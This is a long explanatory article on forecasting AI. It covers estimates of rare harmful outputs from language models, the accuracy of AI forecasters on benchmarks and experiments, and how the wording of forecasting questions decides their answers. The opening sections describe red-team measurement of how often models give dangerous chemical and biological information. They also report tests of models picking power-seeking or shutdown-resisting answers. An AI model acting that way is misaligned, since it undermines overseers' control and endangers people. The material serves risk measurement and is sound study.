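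Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using four of Anthropic's models. They had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 subjects. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes.

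A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error over all sample sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. It is safer to forecast too high a failure rate than too low, and only 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of using the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

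The researchers also tested whether different standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would make it choose power-seeking or shutdown-resisting answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Their average error rose to 0.14 when no instructions in the test sample had made the model favour the bad option, which is when a forecast matters most.

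Small probabilities can also add up to a large risk when no single query is especially dangerous. Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one failure among up to 500,000 queries. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

In all these tests, the later queries came from the same source as the earlier ones. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and the researchers did not test how accurate the forecasts are when that happens. Widely used models also process billions of queries a day, far more than in any of the tests. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and extending the pattern downwards. In some lakes, though, the temperature drops suddenly at a deeper layer, which shallow readings would miss.

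A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), measures each query's risk more efficiently. It uses 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to forecast the risk for the other 70%. This is an easier test, because the forecast covers little more than twice as many queries as the sample, and the full set contains only 309 distinct requests, each worded in 25 ways.

Both OpenAI's method and Anthropic's require running the finished model, so neither can predict the failure rate of an untrained model. The rates of earlier models are a poor substitute because they can change sharply between releases. In real use, hateful replies went from 11 in 100,000 with GPT-5 to 38 with GPT-5.1, 18 with GPT-5.2, and 39 with GPT-5.4.

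## Can AI systems predict what models will achieve?

Language models have become good at forecasting general events, and on one major test the best systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters. They are less reliable at forecasting the results of AI research. They can often predict whether a change to a model will help, but they are much worse at predicting how much, and they have difficulty ranking models released after their own training data ends.

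### General forecasting

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of AI forecasters. A program generates its dataset questions from data series such as share prices and economic indicators, and its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the test can no longer distinguish several systems from superforecasters.

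The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final answer. Its p-value in the comparison with superforecasters is 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind are about 0.15. The test therefore didn't detect a clear difference between these systems and the superforecasters, but there may still be one.

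Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast* (2026), disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the AI systems are answering questions from 2026, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to extrapolate from the old human results. The institute accepts that this becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which are more accurate. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

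Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt, and a system that repeats those prices can score well without making its own forecasts. It is unknown whether the leading systems do this.

On Metaculus, by contrast, a team of the site's professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests between July 2024 and June 2025. The bots' scores relative to the professionals were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, where 0 means equal accuracy, although the −8.9 could be due to chance. These contests ended a year before the ForecastBench announcement, so they don't refute it. But professionals still led individual bots on Metaculus's continuous ranking in May 2026, and on a straight-line extrapolation, the bots would catch up around June 2027.

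An AI forecaster's rank depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. In Metaculus's spring 2026 cup, a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but also 33rd of the 54 who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions.

Better models make better forecasters. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions and determine the answers several months later. An estimated 95% of those answers were correct. On these questions, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better), GPT-5 had 0.149, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and older model, had 0.179.

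### Why backtests can mislead

ForecastBench and Metaculus use questions about events that have not happened yet. Many other studies use backtests, where leakage can make an AI forecaster look much better than it is. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the term "parametric leakage" when the outcome is in the training data, and "feature leakage" when later information reaches the model in another way, such as through search.

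Researchers can reduce parametric leakage by asking only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. They must then control what a search tool returns, and date filters often fail. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, searched for news published before each question but had to remove some later articles that got through. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, asked GPT-5 to predict results that had already appeared in papers. When GPT-5 used its built-in web search, about 70% of the source papers became identifiable, so the team switched to a search tool that excluded those papers.

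Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, give a measure of how much leakage can matter. They asked models to predict the month in which a scientific advance would become public, and scored each answer as exp(−0.1*d*), where *d* is the error in months. An exact answer scores 1, and an answer that is off by ten months scores 0.37. The table covers only advances made public after each model's knowledge cutoff.

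| Model | No search | Search limited to earlier information | Unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

A forecaster who always missed by 14 months would score about 0.24, and one who always missed by three months about 0.75. With unrestricted search, GPT-5.4 could find the published advance and read its date. A researcher with a faulty date filter might have mistaken much of the resulting improvement for forecasting skill.

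### Forecasting scientific advances

These date questions are part of CUSP, a test that Wu and colleagues built from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. About a quarter of the advances are in AI. For each advance, a model may have to predict whether it will happen, pick which of four methods will achieve it, propose its own method, or predict the date.

GPT-5.4 was the best of six models at choosing the method, with 79% correct, where guessing would give 25%. An AI grader gave the model's own proposals 5.0 out of 10. The model correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and its predicted dates were 9.5 months too late on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that models understand science much better than they can predict its progress. The way they built the questions explains part of the result,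 though their conclusion may still be true.

In the questions about whether an advance will happen, the expected answer is "yes" for real findings and "no" for altered versions of them. For example, a question about metal catalysts adds the condition that the particles are smaller than 2 nanometres, which the original study's summary doesn't mention. GPT-5.4 missed the added condition even when it could search the whole web. A model can therefore fail these questions by overlooking a small change in wording. Some "no" answers are also doubtful, because a claim that one study doesn't support may still be true.

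GPT-5.4's other results support this reading. It was right about 50% of the time on advances from before its knowledge cutoff, and only 55% of the time on later ones when it had unrestricted search. Since it did little better than chance even when the answer may have been in its training data or available through search, its 49% accuracy without search is weak evidence about its ability to forecast.

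People did better on these questions. On a sample of 100 AI advances, they were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, while GPT-4o was right 52.5% of the time with the same background material. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Wu and colleagues did not test a newer model against people. The participants also answered after many of the advances had happened. They skipped any they recognised, but they still had whatever else they had learned about AI since then.

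The date questions have a different flaw, which is that Wu and colleagues asked only about advances that had happened by March 2026. This makes even a perfect forecaster's dates look too late. Suppose there are 100 possible advances, each equally likely to occur at any time in the next ten years. The best median forecast for each is five years. A researcher who looks back after two years will find that about 20 have occurred, on average one year after the forecast was made, and will conclude that the forecasts were four years too late. Including the other 80 advances would correct this impression, but the test omits them.

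The models may still have some real tendency to predict dates that are too late. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues asked them when the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, would rise from 79.6% to 83%. Every model predicted a date later than May, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%. This is better evidence than the backtest because nobody knew the outcome when the models answered. But it is only one question, and events that happen early are the first that can be scored, which can make forecasts look too late.

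The models predicted the dates of advances better in AI than in other fields. Their average date score was 0.48 for AI, compared with 0.29 for medicine and 0.20 for chemistry. But they chose the correct method less often for AI (53%) than for environmental science (65%).

### Predicting the result of an experiment

Developers improve models by trying many small changes and keeping those that work. An AI system that could predict which changes will work would therefore help forecast future models. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested this directly in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026).

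The researchers took eight past contests from Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, and started each with a working program of middling quality. Three AI models proposed and implemented 288 changes. To get a range of outcomes, the researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it while still being plausible. Five models then predicted the new score from the original program, its score, the proposed change and the new code. After excluding failed runs and unusable predictions, the researchers had 269 changes left.

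Because the contests use different scoring rules, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation (σ) of the changes in that contest. They then plotted the predicted changes against the actual ones and fitted a straight line:

*predicted change* = *slope* × *actual change* + *constant*

R² measures how closely the points follow the line. It is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes, so it is 1 if the points lie exactly on the line and 0 if the predictions have no linear relation to the results. The slope measures how large the predicted changes are relative to the actual ones. With a slope of 0.5, an actual change of 2σ goes with a prediction of 1σ on average. The table gives both, along with the slope of the line for predicting the actual change from the model's forecast. This second slope equals R² divided by the first.

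| Model | R² | Slope (predicted from actual) | Slope (actual from predicted) | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

An R² of 0.49 is useful for choosing experiments. If predictions and results follow bell curves, the change that Opus 5.5 ranks highest will on average give about 70% of the gain from the best change available. But its R² varied from 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. In the dog-breed contest, it predicted that one adjustment would lower the score by 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ.

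The 82% accuracy on direction is less impressive than it looks, because someone who knew only which changes were meant to help would have been right up to about 74% of the time, based on the rates Bansal and colleagues report. The models were not told this, but they may have been able to guess it from some of the proposals.

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes below 1 that all five models underestimate large changes. The models did underestimate changes that turned out to be large, but this doesn't mean that they should make bolder predictions. Suppose a forecaster knows half of what determines each result and always predicts the average outcome given that knowledge. These are the best predictions it can make, yet they vary less than the results do, and the slope is 0.5. In general, such a forecaster's slope equals R². All five models had slopes above their R², so their predictions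 were, if anything, too bold. For example, when Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1σ, the actual improvement averaged about 0.8σ.

Selecting cases by their outcome makes a forecaster look biased, as with the dates in CUSP. Someone choosing between experiments has only the prediction, so it is more useful to fit the line the other way, estimating the outcome from the prediction.

Training a frontier model differs from these contests. Each run used ordinary processors or a single graphics chip and stopped after 15 minutes, and each change was small and separate. Frontier developers make many changes at once, some of which interact, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. The contests are also public, so the models may have learned from other people's solutions. Each change ran only once, so luck accounts for part of the results, and nobody knows how high an R² a perfect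 forecaster could have reached.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested forecasts on a task closer to the training of language models. They collected records of 682 real training runs, showed AI systems the settings, code and first 20% of each run, and asked them to predict the rest of the curve. On their skill scale, repeating the last observed value scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1. On loss curves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.65, only slightly better than the 0.62 of a curve-fitting program that did not use the settings or code.

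In reinforcement learning, where the curve shows the rewards a model earns, Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting program scored 0.13. The language models therefore helped most where simple extrapolation fails, but they were less accurate there. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored −0.15, which is worse than repeating the last value. No method reliably detected runs that were about to fail. This is discouraging for forecasts of new models, because much of those models' improvement now comes from reinforcement learning.

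In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained 36 pairs of small language models and froze part of the network in one model of each pair. The freeze happened after the part of the loss curve that the forecasting models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, were shown. Given a written description of the change, both correctly predicted which model would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Sol also predicted that the freeze would raise the loss by 0.098, close to the actual 0.116. However, all 36 pairs tested the same change, with different settings and random starting points. A forecaster who knew that this change was harmful would get every pair right, so the result is much weaker evidence than 36 independent successes.

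All these forecasts concern loss or reward in a training run whose settings the forecaster can see, not what the finished model will be able to do.

### Predicting a score from a description

Park and colleagues had AI systems forecast benchmark scores directly. They collected 2,290 results from 1,519 papers, described each test without giving its name or any scores, and asked the systems what percentage GPT-4 or GPT-4o had achieved. A description might include the type of question, the number of answer options and the instructions to the model, but it did not include sample questions.

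On results published in 2025, GPT-5's predictions were off by 14.8 percentage points on average. Always predicting the average score would have been off by 23.0 points, and a real forecaster wouldn't know that average in advance. GPT-5 also predicted 79 results soon after the papers appeared, before search engines had indexed them. Its error on these was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, so leakage is unlikely to explain its success.

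A typical error of 15 points is small enough to tell an easy test from a very hard one, but too large for most forecasts of a new model. If GPT-5 predicts 60%, a result of 45% or 75% would be a typical error. During 2025, the record on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 9 points after the announcement of o3, so a forecast this imprecise could easily have missed the whole improvement.

GPT-5 was better at predicting which part of a benchmark would be harder for the same model. Its confidence was also informative. On the 23 new results where it was more than 50% confident, its average error was 9.3 points. Seven doctoral students who predicted 20 scores each were off by 19.6 points, but that group is too small to represent human experts.

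Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors in predicted accuracy. In about a third, the forecaster had predicted a score too close to random guessing. In another third, it had underestimated how mistakes accumulate over several steps of reasoning. The forecaster also predicted lower scores when questions had more answer options, with an average drop of 15.6 points between the fewest and the most options, but the researchers did not check whether real scores fall by that much.

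The main limitation is that GPT-5 was predicting how two older, widely discussed models would do on new tests. Forecasting an unreleased model is the opposite problem, since the model is new and the tests may be familiar.

### Can a model forecast its successor?

A search of the literature in December 2026 found no scored test in which a language model forecast its own successor's abilities. The closest evidence is in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026), which tested whether models can rank other AI systems, including some released after the ranking model's knowledge cutoff.

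Shan and colleagues gave a model the name of an AI system, a few public facts about it and some sample questions from a benchmark, and asked what share of the questions the system would answer correctly. For systems from before the cutoff, three leading models put 77% to 80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 64% for assuming that the newer system is better. Nearly all of this accuracy came from the system's name. In another set of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly when given only the name and 82.0% when given the full description.

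On four of five large benchmarks, Opus 5.5's estimates accounted for 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but only 7% to 42% of the differences in difficulty between questions. Like human forecasters, AI forecasters can therefore judge which model is stronger overall much better than they can identify the questions a model will get wrong.

On a table of public scores from Epoch AI, Opus 5.5 beat the release-date rule, which assumes that newer systems are better, by 16 percentage points for older systems but by only 8 for systems released after its cutoff. The 8 points came from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against those of other developers. Among new systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, Opus 5.5 did no better than the release-date rule, which is all a forecaster needs to predict that a successor will be an improvement.

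GPT-4.1, whose training data ends in June 2024, lost its advantage over the release-date rule after that cutoff. It beat the rule by 14 or 21 points before the cutoff, depending on how Shan and colleagues weighted the benchmarks, and was 3 points better or 4 points worse afterwards. They found that a simple statistical formula based on names, developers and release dates lost about as much accuracy on the new systems as Opus 5.5 did. The new systems may therefore be harder to rank for reasons unrelated to the cutoff.

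Ranking systems is also easier than predicting their scores. In a small pilot with 13 results from systems released from June 2026 onwards, Opus 5.5's predictions had a typical error of 30 percentage points, hardly better than the 32 points from answering 50% every time. Scores on other benchmarks were much more useful, putting 83% of pairs of new systems in the right order, but they are available only after someone has tested the new system.

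CUSP includes some real forecasts of future scores, but they are for the best system at a given date rather than a named successor. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues told six models the current records on three benchmarks and asked them to predict the records 6, 12 and 18 months later. On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, where the record was 56.8%, the forecasts ranged from 59% to 68% for October 2026 and from 62% to 74% for October 2027. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the record was already 94.6%, so the forecasts for October 2026 were all between 95.2% and 96.5%.

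Wu and colleagues don't score these forecasts, but some are inconsistent. DeepSeek R1 predicted that the record on Humanity's Last Exam would be 64% in April 2027 and 62% in October 2027. GPT-OSS-20B predicted that the record with tools would fall from 75% to 73% between October 2026 and April 2027. A record can't fall, so neither model's answers fit a single forecast of progress.

The missing test would be simple to run. Before evaluating its next model, a developer could have the current model predict the results on a fixed list of tasks under stated conditions, then compare the accuracy of those predictions with that of a trend line and of human forecasts. The test would have to cover several generations of models, because a model that is better or worse than expected tends to be so on many tasks at once, so its scores together count as only one independent test of the forecaster.

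### Old knowledge and new information

A model asked about its successor starts with outdated information. GPT-5.4's training data ends in August 2025, about seven months before its release. If METR's time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, the best models' horizon would have grown fourfold in that time. A forecast that treated the last horizon the model knew about as current would be too low by the same factor, even with the right growth rate.

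Outdated training data doesn't affect every model equally. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, and in CUSP its predicted dates were 36 months too late on average. Llama 3.3's data ends only two months later, but its dates were just 5 months late. CUSP asked only about advances that happened, which affects both figures, so the difference between the models is more informative than either number. A model's tendency to guess near or distant dates seems to matter at least as much as its training cutoff.

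Giving the model current information, through search or in the prompt, can correct its starting point, but the model may still underestimate the pace of progress. The prompt for the OSWorld-Verified question included the current record, and all six models still predicted that a score of 83% would come later than it did.

Search can also introduce errors. Karkar and Chopra gave four models from 2025 up to ten news extracts for each question. On technology questions, accuracy fell from 68% to 52% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 64% to 48% for DeepSeek R1 and from 72% to 64% for GPT-4.1, while GPT-5 stayed at 68%. There were only 25 technology questions, so the largest drops amount to only four answers each. On finance questions, all four models did better with the extracts.

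News articles sometimes led models to make mistakes. One question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, a model correctly took MATS to be a training programme that opens applications every year. When the search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model changed its answer to "no". In other cases, models gave too much weight to rumours or to the latest headlines. Forecasts about an unreleased AI model are prone to the same errors, since much of the news before a release is rumour.

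Giving an AI system more relevant information improves its forecasts more than letting it do additional searching. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three similar training runs, its error in predicting loss curves fell by 39%. Letting it run code and search the literature did not improve its predictions. For a forecast of the next frontier model, the equivalent of those three curves would be the developer's records of its own recent training runs, which cannot be found through a public search.

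## How does the wording of a question decide the answer?

Suppose someone asks in December 2026, "Will OpenAI's next model be able to do a week of a programmer's work?" Two forecasters can agree on exactly how good the model will be and still give opposite answers, because the question doesn't specify which system counts, which version of the task it must do, what help it may have, how many attempts and how much compute it gets, what counts as success, who must report the result, by when, or what happens if nobody runs the test.

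### The eight parts of a question

Developers choose model names late, so anyone who puts a future model's name in a question is guessing. Two prediction markets on the release of GPT-4.5 dealt with this differently. *Will GPT-4.5 be released by February 28?* counted either a product of that name or one that people recognised as GPT-4's successor. *When will OpenAI release GPT-4.5?*, on the play-money site Manifold, allowed a different name such as "Orion", but only if OpenAI still referred to the model as GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had released the same model as Orion and never mentioned GPT-4.5, the first market could have resolved "yes" and the second "no".

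The set of tasks can also vary. RE-Bench has seven research engineering tasks, and Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* specified the best score on "the original 7". In a May update, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) listed an approximate record that covered only five of them. A model that averages 1.0 on those five and 0.3 on the other two averages 0.8 on all seven, so whether it reaches a threshold of 1.0 depends on which tasks the question counts. LiveCodeBench Pro raises a similar issue because its problem set keeps changing. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set for the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute expects that scores on later sets may be lower, but its question will still resolve at 33% or more. A question about the score on the last set of the year could have a lower answer.

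The answer can depend on how much help the question lets the AI have, from people or from software. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If a mathematician finds a proof and AI supplies one crucial step, the answer to that question is probably "yes", but it would be "no" if AI had to solve the problem alone. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* allowed any amount of scaffolding, which is software built around a model. A model that loses to the community with a simple prompt could therefore still count as out-forecasting it if someone spent months building software that made the model good enough to win.

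The number of attempts a question allows can reverse the answer for the same model. A model with a 30% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt will probably fail if it gets one attempt, but it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. A limit on compute can also reverse the answer.

The answer can depend on whether "success" means one example or many. In Manifold's *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game*, a trader imagined an AI that had never trained on strategy games, played Civilization very well the first time and then got stuck on StarCraft. The question's creator replied that one new type of game was enough, so this AI would count. Someone who thought the question was about new games in general would have answered "no".

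Some questions depend on who reports the result. One question in Metaculus's version of the 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would report a cybersecurity risk rating of Medium or higher, before safeguards, for one of its systems. If outside testers found such a risk and OpenAI disagreed, the answer would be "no", although a question about the risk itself might resolve "yes". The forecaster therefore has to predict the company's judgment as well as the model's abilities.

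A deadline can apply to an ability or to the event that demonstrates it. Traders disagreed about which one applied in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. One pointed out that the original wording referred to the technical capability existing at the end of 2025. If a model released that December had solved July's problems without having seen them, the capability would have existed in time, but no AI would have won gold at the contest. The disagreement stopped mattering when AI reached gold level in July.

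Questions about rates of progress also need a rule for the starting point. In a question on Manifold about METR's time horizons, a trader asked what to do about months in which nobody released a record-setting model. GPT-5, released in August, was still the best model available in September 2025, and its horizon was more than double that of the best model available in March. Comparing those two months shows a doubling within six months, while skipping September because it had no new record leaves nothing to compare.

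Finally, a question may depend on a test that nobody runs. The Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges tried to tell chatbots from people, ended after 2019, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as ambiguous. Other questions set a default for unclear or missing results. Manifold's *Will GPT5 show clear signs of diminishing returns?* resolves "no" if the signs are unclear. If no result appears, the question about out-forecasting Metaculus resolves to its author's own probability that someone could do it with an existing model and four months of one engineer's time.

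The right forecast depends on how the question resolves by default. Suppose the next model has a 60% chance of passing a test, and its developer would publish a pass 90% of the time and a failure 40% of the time.

| If the developer publishes nothing | Correct probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| The question resolves "no" | 54% |
| A judge works out the true answer | 60% |
| The platform annuls the question | 77% |

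The last figure is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.16), the share of published results that are passes. All three probabilities describe the same model and the same developer.

### Three clauses and the models they met

In the 2022 LessWrong thread about GPT-4, the forecaster who predicted that it would play an unfamiliar board game poorly was unusually careful to define which system the prediction covered. It applied to any model, large or small, that OpenAI revealed within two years and that either was called GPT-4 or was "clearly" the successor to GPT-3, unless OpenAI had trained it specifically on that task.

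OpenAI released a model called GPT-4 about seven months later, so the forecaster didn't need the second description. But the word "or" could have made the result ambiguous. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 with a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which one could also call GPT-3's successor. If GPT-3.5 had failed at the board game and GPT-4 had succeeded, the prediction would have been right about one model and wrong about the other. OpenAI also released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o within the two years, and the clause doesn't specify whether a success by either would refute the prediction. The wording "the first model named GPT-4" would have avoided both problems.

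A spreadsheet survey from early 2024 did include the word "first". Forecasters predicted how the best system based on GPT-4.5, including improvements made after its initial training, would score on seven benchmarks six months after the release of the first model with that name. If OpenAI never used the name, none of the questions would resolve. If GPT-4.5 existed but nobody ran it on a particular benchmark, the question about that benchmark would be ambiguous.

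OpenAI released a model called GPT-4.5 at the end of February 2025, so the survey's measuring date fell at the end of August. By then OpenAI had announced GPT-5, and the Metaculus question by H559 (2023) on the date of that announcement had resolved to 7 August. The clause therefore applied to a model that OpenAI had already superseded, and GPT-5's results would count only if GPT-5 was "GPT-4.5-based".

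Outsiders often can't tell what a model is based on. Shortly before GPT-4.5 appeared, Manifold's *How much will gpt-4.5 inference cost?* described OpenAI's o3 as probably a further-trained version of Orion, the model the question was meant to cover. If that was right, o3's results would have counted in the survey, even though o3 had a different name and OpenAI announced it two months earlier, but none would have counted if o3 came from another base model.

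The survey let people forecast for GPT-5 or for a fixed date instead. Its author expected similar numbers for GPT-4.5 and for the end of 2024, but the two questions turned out to be quite different. The end of 2024 came eight months before the GPT-4.5 measuring date, and the frontier score at the end of 2024 included o3 whatever its base model was. One of the seven tests used five tasks from Anthropic's evaluation of whether a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. That question could resolve only if someone ran OpenAI's model on those tasks, which depended on cooperation between rivals.

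The third clause names three models that did not yet exist. Metaculus' *Will AI capabilities plateau with the next generation* opened in May 2024. Forecasters gave a 3% chance of a plateau with OpenAI's GPT-5, and an 8.5% chance each with Anthropic's "Claude 4 Opus" and Google DeepMind's "Gemini 2 Ultra".

OpenAI released GPT-5 under the expected name, 25 days before the scheduled resolution on 1 September 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 that May, and the different word order in its name is no reason to reject it. Google released several Gemini 2 models, but none called Ultra. If "Gemini 2 Ultra" meant Google's best model of that generation, a judge could substitute another Gemini 2 model and answer the question. If it meant a model with that name, the question rested on a false assumption, and a judge would usually annul it.

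The word "plateau" leaves more room for disagreement than the names do. Two weeks after GPT-5's release, Newport wrote in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that it was only marginally better than earlier models at some uses and worse at others. A reader who agreed could answer "yes". But GPT-5's time horizon was more than double that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released less than six months earlier, which supports "no". Part of the difference comes from which earlier model GPT-5 is compared with. It came out a few months after o3 and more than two years after GPT-4, so it can be a small improvement on the previous release and a large one on the previous generation. A forecast of 3% gets a nearly perfect score of 0.0009 if the answer is "no" and a terrible score of 0.94 if it is "yes", so the result could depend on how "plateau" is defined.

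### One score and two thresholds

Two questions about the same undisputed score can have opposite answers if they are worded differently. The highest score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a forecaster had given a probability of 0.7 to each of two questions.

| Question about the record at the end of 2025 | Answer | Brier score of a 0.7 forecast |
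|---|---|---|
| Will it be at least 80%? | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Will it be at least 85%? | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

The forecaster looks good on the first question but does worse on the second than someone who answered 50%.

A consistent forecaster would normally give the higher threshold a lower probability. Someone whose beliefs followed a bell curve centred on 84%, with a standard deviation of 6 points, would give about 75% to the first question and 43% to the second, and would score 0.06 and 0.19. The scores still differ by a factor of three, even though both come from the same belief, which was about 3 points too high. We learn much more about a forecaster by asking for the whole distribution, or for several thresholds, than by asking either question alone.

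The "yes" at 80% is also fragile. Anthropic's self-reported score of 80.9% cleared the threshold by fewer than five of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. A question that required an outside evaluator, or one standard scaffold for every model, could easily have resolved "no" at 80% as well. These conditions would matter little with a threshold of 60%. But a question author can't know in advance where the result will fall, so the conditions need to be exact even when they look unimportant.

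### A share is not a probability

Readers can misunderstand a forecast number even when the question has clear criteria. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks.

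The question was "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. On average, experts answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues at first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress, but it was the average forecast of the share of panelists who would choose that scenario.

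In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a forecaster who is 51% sure that 30% of panelists will choose a scenario and one who is 99% sure of it both answer "30%". Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, where a candidate's expected vote share of 55% is different from the candidate's probability of winning.

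The relation between the two quantities is simple if one considers only whether progress is rapid or not. Let *q* be the probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share who will choose it if it doesn't. Then

expected share = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

According to titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. In titotal's example, *q* is 23%, *a* is about 86% and *b* is about 20%, so the expected share is 35%, much higher than the forecaster's probability of rapid progress. If the institute scored by absolute error, the best answer would be the median, which is 20% in this example.

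The formula can also be used in reverse, and the table shows what an answer of 23% would imply about *q* under three assumptions about the panel.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Implied probability of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% | 20% | 5% |

The original report was correct only if experts expected the panel to be unanimous and right. A fairly small amount of expected disagreement reduces the probability from 23% to 5%.

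A footnote in the report described another quantity, the probability that panelists would choose "rapid". If this means the probability that "rapid" is the panel's most common choice, titotal calculates that someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance could reasonably answer 36%. The calculation assumes that the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't.

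The institute corrected the text by early December 2025, after discussions with Bouchard and titotal. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This description is accurate, but respondents had already answered the question as they understood it. One superforecaster admitted misreading it, and titotal suspects that many others did too, because the scenarios ran to more than three pages with no reminder of the question at the end. The 23% may therefore be an average of answers based on several different readings of the question.

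The institute had good reason to ask about the panel, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that the question also separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what that expert expects other people to conclude. But one number can't express both the expert's opinion and the conclusion they expect from the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is equally likely to happen or not, or from someone who thinks the panel will choose at random. To fix this, titotal proposes asking for the probability of each scenario directly, then asking a separate question about the panel that the institute can score.

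Bouchard also criticised the scenarios because a respondent who expected almost no progress still had to allocate votes among the three, and even the slow one was ambitious. Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's level by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. A report author replied that "best match" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Readers disagree so widely about the same description that the panel's votes in 2030 will depend partly on how each panelist interprets it.

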